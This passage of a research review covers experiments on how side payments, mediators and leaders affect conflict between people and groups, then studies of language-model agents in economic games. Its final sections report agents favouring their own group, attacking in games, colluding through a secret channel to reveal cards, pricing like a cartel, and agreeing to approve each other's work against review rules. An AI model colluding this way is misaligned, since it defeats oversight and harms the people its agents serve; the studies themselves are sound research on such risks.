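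Players spent 75 to 83 tokens in all these fights instead of the intended 50, so they earned only 20 to 34 tokens from an average contest, compared with 52 from the sure payment. The tie-breaking rule also reduced the number of fights. If either side could have started a fight by itself, as in most real conflicts, single players would have fought in about 80 percent of encounters instead of 55 percent.

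The safe option in Wuhan gave each side only 26 percent of the prize and the rest went to nobody, so it was less attractive than a typical settlement. Single players still chose it almost half the time. The American responders accepted only 17 percent of binding offers worth up to a third of the prize. This comparison between laboratories is loose, but it suggests that the American responders objected more to a rival keeping the rest than to the small amount.

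### The missing test with groups

The experimenters provided the sure payment in Wuhan, so the study doesn't show whether one group would pay another for peace. Ke and colleagues list earlier experiments on side payments, unequal strength and commitment, but all of them used individual players rather than groups. No experiment published since then appears to have let one group offer another a side payment, or let two groups toss a coin for the prize.

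In theory, rivals could buy peace. In the contest with two groups of four and a prize of 1,000 tokens per winning member, the fight is worth 437.5 tokens to each member if members are selfish. A binding payment of between 437.5 and 562.5 tokens per member would therefore leave both groups better off. If members fight for their group's joint earnings, they fight harder, so the fight is worth only 250 tokens each and the range of payments that would work widens to between 250 and 750.

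But a group has to raise the money, and each member would rather leave that to her teammates. If the payment is non-binding, everyone in the group that receives it also has to hold back. American responders honoured offers of 20 to 40 tokens a third of the time. If four group members each decided alone with that same chance of holding back, all four would hold back only about 1 percent of the time. Groups that can discuss the offer might hold back much more often, or they might plan to take the money and fight.

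### Does paying for peace reward threats?

Paying a rival not to fight may encourage others to become rivals. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a study by Laura Schechter in which 42 percent of rural households in Paraguay admitted giving gifts to people who might steal from them. Such gifts may prevent a theft, but they also reward people for seeming likely to steal.

In theory, this objection is weaker than it sounds. A selfish proposer offers only what the responder could expect to gain from fighting, so someone deciding whether to become a rival, or how heavily to arm, would get the same reward without side payments. For example, with a prize of 100 tokens, a responder who raised her strength from equal to the proposer's to 1.5 times as much would expect to gain 36 tokens from a fight instead of 25, and the payment needed to satisfy her would rise by the same 11 tokens.

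The experimental results make the objection much stronger. Without side payments, people fought so wastefully that being a rival earned them only 0.7 tokens a round. Responders earned 14.0 tokens when the proposer could make a non-binding offer and 20.1 when she could make a binding one. Side payments therefore made it far more profitable to be a threat, because responders shared in the savings from peace. New threats could also exhaust the prize quickly, since accepted binding offers averaged 27.7 tokens and a proposer with a prize of 60 could buy off only two rivals at that average.

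Paying a rival to back down is collusion when the competition between them benefits other people. For example, when a drug's patent expires, its maker may pay a competitor to delay a cheaper version. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that these deals delay the cheaper drug by 17 months on average and cost consumers about 3.5 billion dollars a year.

None of these experiments let the person receiving the payment create the threat. The computer assigned the role of responder, and responders could not arm before the bargaining began. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their results may change if players can arm beforehand.

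An experiment could test this directly by letting a third person choose, before each round, between a safe wage and becoming a rival for the prize. The earnings in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment suggest that she should take a wage of 10 tokens when payments are impossible and become a rival when they are allowed, even if they are non-binding.

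## Can a mediator or a leader stop a fight?

Rivals who can't agree on a payment or a coin toss may turn to someone outside the conflict. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) cites a survey that found mediation in about half of all wars between states since the First World War. A powerful mediator can pay or threaten the rivals, but in theory even one with no money, no private knowledge and no power to enforce anything can prevent some fights.

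### How a powerless mediator could help

The idea comes from the game theorist Roger Myerson, and Casella and colleagues tested a later version of it. Two players have to share 100 points. Each is either strong or weak, and only she knows her own strength. If they fight instead of agreeing on a split, 30 points are destroyed. Players of equal strength then get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one gets all 70.

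Suppose half of all players are strong. A strong player who knows nothing about her rival can expect 52.5 points from a fight, so she turns down an equal split. Telling each other the truth would help, but weak players have a reason to lie. If a weak player admits she is weak to a strong rival, the rival will demand 70 points and leave her 30. If she claims to be strong and the rival believes her, she can get 70 from another weak player and still get at least 30 from a strong one.

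With a mediator, each player reports her strength in confidence. The mediator then recommends a split or refuses to mediate, in which case the players fight. They also fight if either of them rejects the recommendation. These are the rules that should prevent the most fights:

| Reports to the mediator | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 for the strong player with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
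| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise no mediation |

If everybody is honest and accepts, 87.5 percent of pairs avoid a fight. Weak players have no reason to lie, because posing as strong sometimes leads to a fight they lose. A weak player expects 43.75 points whether she lies or tells the truth.

Strong players accept an equal split because it doesn't tell them whom they are facing. A strong player who receives this offer can work out that her rival is strong with probability 4/7. A fight would therefore bring her

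4/7 · 35 + 3/7 · 70 = 50

points, exactly what the mediator has offered. If she knew that her rival was weak, she would fight. Blurring the information therefore also protects weak players who tell the truth, since they sometimes get 50 points from a strong rival instead of 30.

The mediator has to be willing to walk away, even though she wants peace, because if she always recommended a split, weak players could pretend to be strong without risking a fight.

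### More honesty, but no more peace

Casella and colleagues tried this with 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Everyone played 20 rounds in which rivals sent messages to each other and 20 in which they sent messages to a computer that followed the best rules. The rules were displayed on a screen in the laboratory throughout. In other rounds, a third participant mediated and could recommend whatever she liked. Players met new rivals every round.

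In half of the sessions, the share of strong players was lower, at one in three. Weak players are then more tempted to lie because they are more likely to meet another weak player. The best mediator therefore has to refuse more often, and she never obscures what she knows.

| | Half strong: weak players who admitted it | Half strong: peace | A third strong: weak players who admitted it | A third strong: peace |
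|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to tell the truth to the computer as to their rivals. Confidentiality therefore made them more honest, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more frequent than with direct talk.

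When half of the players were strong, a small amount of lying was enough to undermine the plan. If a third of weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered an equal split has slightly more reason to think her rival is weak, and a fight is worth about 51 points to her instead of 50. By refusing the split, she gains 1 point on average and destroys 30. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of these offers. In theory, selfish players would have rejected all of them once anyone was lying, so the players were more peaceful than selfishness predicts, but not enough for the plan to work.

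When only a third of players were strong, many strong players hid their strength from the computer and then rejected its offer. They lost nothing by doing this, since a strong player gets 70 points from a weak rival either way, but the weak rival ended up 30 points worse off. Casella and colleagues suggest that the strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

Most of these departures from the plan cost players little. More than 90 percent of strong players earned within 5 percent of the most they could have earned, given how others behaved. The best rules in theory make honesty and acceptance only just worthwhile, so Casella and colleagues suggest trying rules that give players a clearer reason to comply. They also describe rules that never blur information, for the sessions with equal numbers of strong and weak players. In theory, these would achieve 80 percent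 peace, less than the best rules, but a few lies would not give honest strong players a reason to reject an offer. Such rules might do better in practice, but the experiment did not test them.

Human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their recommendation, 20 if either rejected it and 40 if they refused to mediate. When half of the players were strong and both rivals claimed to be strong, the mediators refused 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the best rules. The players also didn't know what rules a mediator would follow, so a weak player couldn't tell whether it was safe to be honest. Professional mediators have a reputation to protect, which may make it easier for them to walk away and for others to predict their behavior.

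### Recommendations that tell nobody anything new

A mediator can also publicly tell both sides what to do. An experiment with 200 participants in Mexico City in 2015 tested whether this works when the third party has an obvious interest in the outcome. Two players each chose a peaceful or an aggressive action. If both were peaceful, each earned 95 points, but a peaceful player who faced an aggressive one earned only 10. Each player had her own cost of aggression, c, which varied between 0 and 95, and she didn't know the other player's. An aggressive player earned 95 − c against another aggressive player and 105 − c against a peaceful one.

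If a player thinks her rival will be aggressive with probability p, aggression pays when

c ≤ 10 + 75p.

The more aggression a player expects, the more reason she has to be aggressive. In equilibrium, players are aggressive when their cost is at most 47.5, which happens half of the time.

In some sessions, a third participant saw one player's cost and then publicly announced either the peaceful or the aggressive action. This participant was either a peacemaker, who earned more when both players were peaceful, or a provocateur, who wanted one player to attack and the other to hold back. Everyone knew what the third participant stood to gain.

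Players chose aggression 36.4 percent of the time without a third party, 18.5 percent with a peacemaker and 33.8 percent with a provocateur. Only the peacemaker made a significant difference. Players became more aggressive after the provocateur sent an aggressive message and less aggressive after a peaceful one. About half of the provocateur's messages recommended peace, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

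The messages most likely worked by making one action a focal point, an option that stands out and that each player expects the other to choose. If a peaceful message lowers the expected chance of attack from 50 to 20 percent, for example, aggression pays only for players with a cost of 25 or less. The messages couldn't have worked by conveying information, because neither kind of third party based them on the cost they had seen. Nor did they depend on players trusting the third party's intentions, since players behaved about the same after a peaceful message whether it came from a peacemaker or a provocateur.

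In theory, such an effect should fade. If everyone with a cost below 25 attacked, that would be about 26 percent of players, and players with costs up to about 30 would then gain from attacking too. Repeating this reasoning brings the cutoff back to 47.5. But players' responses to the messages did not change detectably over the twelve paid rounds. Among participants who had already played without a third party, responses to a peacemaker's two messages did not differ significantly, but this comparison is weak because peacemakers so rarely recommended aggression.

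### Rivals' own words against a third party's

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, studied direct talk and third-party recommendations in similar games at the University of Birmingham. In her arms-race experiment, 160 participants each decided once whether to arm. Two unarmed players earned 14 points each, while an unarmed player who faced an armed one earned 3. An armed player earned 19 − c points against an unarmed rival and 14 − c against an armed one, where c is the number of points deducted for arming.

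In this game, fear can spread from a few aggressive people to everyone else. For one player in ten, arming cost 3 points, and these players did best by arming whatever their rival did. For another four in ten, it cost 5.1 points. They lost only 0.1 points by arming against an unarmed rival but gained 5.9 by arming against an armed one, so a 10 percent chance of meeting an armed rival was enough to make them arm. If both these types arm, half of all players are armed. The remaining players, for whom arming cost 8 points, then expect 8.5 points whether they arm or not, so any further doubt about their rival is a reason to arm.

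Without communication, 26 of 40 players armed. In a second version, the least aggressive players had a cost of 9, which should have made it easier for them to hold back, but 22 of 40 players still armed, which was not significantly different. When rivals could write to each other before deciding, 3 of 40 armed in each version. About 4 in every 40 players would be of the type that always gains from arming, so communication reduced arming to roughly the level expected if only those players armed.

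Khan then tested whether a third party could provoke conflict by making a recommendation that both players could see. She ran two experiments with different payoffs and 40 participants in each version. Aggression sometimes rose slightly, but never significantly. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendation, or that mutual peace, with its equal payoffs, was already the obvious choice. They may also have disliked unequal outcomes or wanted the best result for both. With so few participants, she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

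These results suggest that rivals who fear each other may gain more from talking directly than from hearing what a third party wants. Only the rivals themselves can promise to hold back, and they can also answer each other's doubts. But the advantage of direct talk may come partly from being able to say more, because Khan's players could write freely to each other, while the third parties in Mexico City could only choose between two fixed messages.

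### Leaders who can only advise

All these experiments set one person against another, but a leader can influence a whole group from inside. Eisenkopf (2013) tested this in *The Impact of Leadership Incentives in Intergroup Contests* with 296 students at the University of Konstanz. Two groups of two competed over ten rounds for a prize of 1,000 points per winning member. In equilibrium, each group spends 250 points, or 125 per member.

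In three of the four versions, each group also had a leader who could not spend anything on the contest, punish anyone or change what members earned. Before each round, the leader sent both members a message, chatted with each of them separately and then recommended an amount for each to spend. The members couldn't talk to each other directly.

Some leaders received a fixed 1,500 points per round. The others received 1,000 points and could win another 1,000. A "hawk" leader's chance of winning this bonus equaled their own group's share of total spending, so hawks gained if their members spent more. A "dove" leader's chance equaled the other group's share, so doves gained if their members spent less. Both groups in a contest always had the same kind of leader.

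| Leader | Average recommendation per member | Average spending per member | Extra spending for each extra point recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 438 | 385 | 0.69 |
| Fixed pay | 331 | 311 | 0.90 |
| Dove | 281 | 252 | 0.55 |
| None | – | 299 | – |

Members spent significantly more under hawks than under doves. However, neither kind of leader led to spending significantly different from that in groups with a fixed-pay leader or no leader. Even under doves, members spent about twice the equilibrium amount.

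Members followed leaders on fixed pay most closely, which suggests that trust matters when a leader can only advise. They were especially reluctant to follow very high or very low recommendations from hawks and doves. When leaders recommended 200 points or less, members spent about 25 points more under doves than under leaders on fixed pay, after allowing for differences in the recommendations. These estimates may overstate leaders' influence, because leaders chatted with members before recommending an amount and may have suggested what members already planned to spend.

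The doves themselves recommended more than twice the equilibrium amount, so distrust alone can't explain the high spending in their groups. They may have cared about their members' chances of winning, as Eisenkopf suggests. Two members who maximised their joint earnings would spend 250 points each, and members led by doves spent almost exactly that. The doves seem to have helped their groups avoid spending more than was good for them, but didn't persuade them to give up a fight they could gain from.

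The way Eisenkopf paid the doves also made it hard for members to trust them. A dove's chance of earning her bonus rose with her group's chance of losing, so members could see her advice to spend less as betrayal. Real peacemakers often gain from peace whichever side does better. Paying leaders a bonus when the two groups' total spending fell would have been a fairer test of whether members will follow a peacemaker.

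Leaders on fixed pay made members act more alike. The average difference between what two teammates spent was 57 points with such a leader and 141 without one. But average spending was about the same either way, so better coordination within groups did not reduce conflict between them.

Eisenkopf cites *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (2013), his paper with André Bächtiger, as evidence that third parties can change how cooperative people are by communicating with them. But in his later experiment on pairs, adding a third party to the rivals' chat made no detectable difference. A third party may add little once rivals can make their own agreement.

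### Giving leaders more power

Eisenkopf argues that leaders need rewards and punishments to get their groups to spend very much or very little. He didn't test this, but other experiments suggest that such powers are more likely to escalate a fight than to stop it. In Abbink and colleagues' contests, members used punishment to make their teammates spend more.

Leaders may use rewards in the same way. In *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, Heine and Riedl compared leaders who set an example with leaders who divided the prize among their followers. Both kinds of leadership mostly increased spending on the contest. Leaders who divided the prize gave larger shares to followers who had spent more, which encouraged spending.

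In the working paper *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest*, leaders reduced conflict only when they could communicate with the leaders of competing groups. Communication between pairs of rivals didn't reduce conflict in Sutter and Strassmair's experiment, but those rivals couldn't talk to their own teammates or reward them for keeping to an agreement. A leader who can talk to the other side and also influence her own members is better able to maintain a truce.

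## Do AI agents respond to the same interventions?

All the evidence so far in this report comes from people. Researchers have also begun to run economic games with AI agents, which are language models that receive the rules in a written prompt and answer with a move. These experiments are cheap, so a researcher can run a game thousands of times and change one sentence of the prompt between runs. But an agent's choice can depend on how that sentence is worded, so a result from a single prompt may not hold for other wordings, even if it comes from thousands of games.

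No published experiment appears to have tested language models in a group contest, an intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) or a money-burning game between groups. In existing experiments, agents either belong to groups but have few ways to harm each other, or can attack but act alone.

### Two teams of agents

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) comes closest to studying a conflict between groups. Two teams of three agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In each round, both agents earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. All six agents in a tournament ran on the same model, one of three small open models. The table shows how often they cooperated.

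| | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 Reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams, with matches only against rivals | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams, with matches against rivals and teammates | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that rivalry and repeated encounters together often make agents more cooperative. But the increase in cooperation came mainly from matches between teammates, so it isn't evidence that the teams treated each other better.

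The instructions alone could explain this pattern. Without teams, each agent's assigned goal was the highest personal score. With teams, the goal was the highest group score or, in the last version, both the highest personal score and the highest group score. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 to 6 points if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't. Cooperating with a rival lowers the agent's own team's total by 1 or 2 points and raises the other team's by 3 or 4. An agent that followed its instructions would therefore cooperate with teammates and defect against rivals.

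Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they had information identifying their opponent. In the last version, however, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so it had more reason to risk cooperating.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science* (2026) includes a nested public goods game with two groups. As in the human version, players cannot harm the other group, so the game can't show what would reduce harm.

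Even cooperation can be hard to interpret in these games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that a prompt with a group target and a fixed number of rounds may suggest an equal split, so an agent that only does the division looks cooperative. If all the players are copies of one model, an agent that responds to the stakes can also behave exactly like one that follows a fixed rule.

### Labels, and what agents have seen others do

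Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether a meaningless label is enough to make agents favour one group over another. They randomly sorted 64 agents into two groups, and each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 treated both equally, and lower numbers favoured the first recipient. In the harshest version, raising one recipient's payoff by 2 points typically lowered the other's by 4.

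In that version, agents chose option 4.7 on average when the first recipient was from their own group and the second was not, compared with about 6.7 when both recipients came from the same group. Option 5 gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider, so the agents were willing to harm the outsider more than they helped the insider. They were more biased when the outsider lost only half as much as the insider gained, choosing option 2.8 on average.

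When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared in every version. A short statement about the other group can therefore have a large effect. However, it protects people rather than rival agents, and the bias could return when agents doubted that the others were human.

Favouring their group cost these agents nothing. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in a setting where giving did have a cost. The models include GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones released as late as September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

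Chen usually put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of one-off choices, some without access to this history. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

When agents could not keep any points, the label alone led GPT-4.1 mini to favour its own side by 6.2 points, giving it about 8 and the other side about 2. When agents could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to 1.8. Across the 12 models with a large label effect, the median gap fell from about 6 points to about 2. The bias in Wang and colleagues' results might shrink in the same way if their agents had to give something up to favour their own side.

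Once giving left agents with less for themselves, what they had seen affected them more than the label did. Chen also replaced the real history with scripted ones to find out which part agents responded to. The table shows favouritism, measured in points, for some of the models.

| | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving costs points | Added by ten rounds of history, giving costs points | Script: each group favours itself | Script: everyone splits evenly | Script: own group favours the other |
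|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied what they had seen their group do. A history of even splits nearly eliminated favouritism, and a history of their own group being generous to the other side led agents to favour that side. There is no known evidence that people's loyalty in contests can be redirected so easily.

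GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of its 592 replies after real rounds, so it would have looked unbiased in a simple test. But it had seen only even splits, because every agent in its games was a copy that started by sharing equally. After a scripted history of favouritism, it favoured its own group too. Agents like this might share fairly when tested with their own copies but favour their own group in a population that already does so. Opus 5.5, the exception, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

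An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Chen repeated the main tests with four wordings of the prompt. The label effect stayed small under all four when agents lost points by giving. The effect of history persisted in nine of the stronger models, but rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced it from 3.8 points to −0.1 in GPT-4.1 mini.

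Nobody appears to have given rival agents a shared identity or a cross-cutting membership. The closest evidence comes from Chen, who moved agents to another group. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one, so a new label can replace an old one. That doesn't show that two groups would stop fighting if they received a common name. Chen's agents also couldn't take points from anyone, so the results concern favouritism rather than destruction.

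### Messages

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents chose at the same time in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent's best outcome was attacking an opponent that did nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents ran on GPT-5 (released in August 2025), GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini. Each version of the game had 80 runs of up to ten periods.

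| | Games that ended in an attack | Of these, attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, end unknown | 52 (65%) | 51 |
| Two agents with public messages, end unknown | 34 (42.5%) | 33 |
| Three agents, end unknown | 65 (81%) | 59 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 (100%) | 60 |

Attacks were less common when agents could send messages, as they are when human rivals can talk. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, but that explanation is doubtful because nearly all the attacks happened in the first period, and agents saw each other's messages only from the second period onward.

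The content of the messages therefore can't explain the fall from 51 first-period attacks to 33. Agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or because the mention of messages in the prompt made the game seem friendlier. In each version, only one game with a peaceful first period later ended in an attack, so the messages had almost nothing left to prevent. A version that promised a message channel but never delivered any messages would help separate these explanations.

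The models also differed widely. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games with an unknown end, with or without messages, while GPT-5 Mini's conflict rate fell by 45 percentage points when it could send messages. Chupilkin did not test other wordings of the prompts.

Messages can also reduce cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested messages in one-off games, mainly with GPT-4o as the reference model, and gave the agents cooperative or selfish personalities. Messages had less effect in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, a kind of assurance game. Human groups who talked to each other in an assurance game reached complete peace. But when a cooperative GPT-4o agent and a selfish one could write to each other in ordinary language, cooperation in the stag hunt dropped to 27 percent.

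A selfish agent's message may have reduced cooperation by warning its partner not to trust it. That can't be the only reason, because random strings of numbers also reduced cooperation, even between two cooperative agents. Extra text in a prompt can evidently change how an agent plays even if the text is unrelated to the game.

No experiment seems to have compared messages within a team of AI agents with messages between rival teams. In experiments with people, this difference mattered most, and private discussions within teams often made contests more destructive. Copies of the same model might not need discussion to coordinate, or discussion might help them plan attacks better.

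### Repetition and memory

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with several other ways to make agents cooperate. They used six model versions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points, and the agents acted as individuals rather than in groups.

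The table gives average earnings in four social dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The second column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as might happen if users switch to better-performing agents.

| | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
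| New partners, whose own record is visible | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their past partners' records also visible | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Agents cooperated much more when they met the same partner again, as people often do. But unlike people in Dal Bó's experiment, agents did not cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round was more likely. Defecting in this game gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so the threat of retaliation can support cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. The test only used chances from 70 to 90 percent, so it doesn't show that agents would cooperate just as much if the chance were below 50 percent.

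When partners changed every round, agents behaved more strangely. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though that gave them less reason to protect their reputation.

In Chupilkin's experiment, all 80 games ended in an attack when agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, although Sonnet had kept the peace when it did not know this. Agents often justified attacking by reasoning backwards from the last period. Leaving the end unknown removed this argument, but 65 percent of games still ended in conflict.

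Longer memories don't reliably help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that remembering more makes agents less willing to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents with new partners cooperated more when they could see fewer past rounds. Wang and colleagues found that bias between groups of agents grew over repeated interactions, and in Chen's experiment favouritism rose with the number of rounds played. Chen's scripted histories suggest that the content of a history matters more than its length, since ten rounds of even splits left almost no favouritism.

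There is less evidence about revenge. Chen had the other group exclude, blame and rob an agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism across the models, with a rise of 2.4 points on GPT-4o and a fall of 2.0 on GPT-5.1. When there was a neutral third group, many agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave their own group, including every agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group rather than the one that had mistreated them. The agents had no way to attack, so the experiment can't show whether they would have left instead of fighting.

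Chen also tested ways to restore an agent's loyalty after its own teammates had mistreated it. A public reprimand from the rest of the group worked better than an apology or the return of the stolen points. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after repayment, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after no response. This helps the group but could harm its rivals, because restoring an agent's loyalty also restores its bias. Chen did not test whether groups could prevent further conflict by reprimanding a member who had attacked the other side.

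### How contracts change a dilemma

A contract changes a game by adding payments that depend on what the players do. The prisoner's dilemma in Tewolde and colleagues' paper shows how this works. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| Without a contract | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

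Each agent earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and earn 1, although they could have earned 2 each.

Now suppose A and B agree in advance that a player who defects must pay the other 2 points. If only B defects, B's payoff drops from 3 to 1 and A's rises from 0 to 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out, and if both cooperate, nobody pays.

| With the contract | B cooperates | B defects |
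|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract adds no points, since the total in each cell is unchanged. Any payment above 1 point would work, because an agent gains 1 point by defecting.

The contract has to bind both agents. If only A promised to pay for defecting, A would cooperate to avoid the payment and B would defect. A would then earn 0, less than the 1 it gets without a contract, so A would have no reason to make the promise alone. Someone also has to observe the agents' actions and enforce the payments.

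In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022; later version 2024), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contracts of this kind can rule out wasteful equilibria but may divide the gains very unequally.

In their own experiment, language models wrote the contracts. Each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. Contracts worked better than the other methods tested, much as binding side payments prevented most fights between people. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the other agent did. In a three-player public goods game, 94 percent would have done so.

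The gains were unequal here too. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on the scale above, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56, though this estimate is imprecise. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. GPT-4o earned only 0.45, so an agent may need a certain level of ability to benefit from a contract.

Contracts between groups of agents remain untested. In the earlier IPD example, each member gains 1 point if her whole group attacks a peaceful rival. A contract that made the attacking group pay 2 points for each member of the other group would remove that gain. But each group would have to agree to the contract and decide who pays if a single member breaks it.

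### Mediators that act for the agents

Mediators in AI research usually have more power than the ones in the human experiments, who could only make recommendations. An agent can let the mediator act for it according to a rule that everyone knows in advance.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, the rule could be to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what an agent earns.

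| | Other agent delegates | Other agent defects | Other agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. The mediator won't let a rival exploit an agent that delegates, so the agent only has to trust the mediator to follow the rule.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents instead of writing its rule by hand. The mediator learned to increase the agents' total reward, subject to constraints that encouraged them to cooperate through it. Ivanov and colleagues argue that training agents simply to maximise everyone's reward leaves them open to exploitation by selfish ones. Tests in simple one-round and repeated games suggested that the method could work.

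Tewolde and colleagues had language models design the mediator's rule and vote on it. In two of the four games, delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of the proposed rules. In the other two, the rate was about 22 percentage points lower. Most models scored between 0.76 and 0.87 with a mediator, but Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24 because they often failed to delegate. In some cases, GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but then chose at random, giving unpredictability as its reason.

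These results are compatible with those of the human experiment, where mediation did not bring more peace. The human players could lie to the mediator and reject its proposal, while the agents had nothing to hide and could not back out after delegating. No test appears to have used a mediator between teams of agents, where each member might decide separately whether to delegate.

### When peace between agents is collusion

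The same contract can support a cartel. Suppose agents A and B set prices for two shops, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The contract makes undercutting unprofitable, which raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, but customers pay higher prices.

The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, treats collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as a separate risk from conflict, in which they fail to cooperate when they should. Tewolde and colleagues recommend caution in using their own results because agents that cooperate with each other may disregard everyone else.

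Some agents collude without a contract. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models played a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. When the prompts covered several rounds, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling on the Nash equilibrium. In this game, cooperation means that firms produce less and charge more. The result depended on the prompt and the model, but it shows why a designer can't treat all cooperation as a success.

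Private channels make it easier for agents to cheat the other players. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in a card game could use a secret channel to collude against the others. In 31 games, the pair sent 1,869 messages, about 80 percent of which revealed private cards. The analysis covers agents that had already adopted the channel, so it does not measure how many agents would accept one.

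*Colosseum* (2026) distinguishes between prompted and unprompted collusion. In one comparison, agents prompted to put their coalition first showed clearer signs of collusion in their messages, while agents without such a prompt mostly wrote harmless ones. A test in which agents are prompted to collude therefore measures whether they can, and may exaggerate how often they would do it on their own.

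Collusion may continue even after the reason for it is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work and could agree to approve it instead of following the review rules. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The experiment tested whether collusion persists after the researchers remove the incentive or replace one of the partners, and the paper's title indicates that it can. This would fit Chen's finding that agents copy what they have seen, because a record of mutual approval could sustain collusion after the incentive is gone.

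Nobody appears to have given rival teams of AI agents a communication channel or a contract and then measured both how much less the teams harm each other and how much more they collude against the people they work for.
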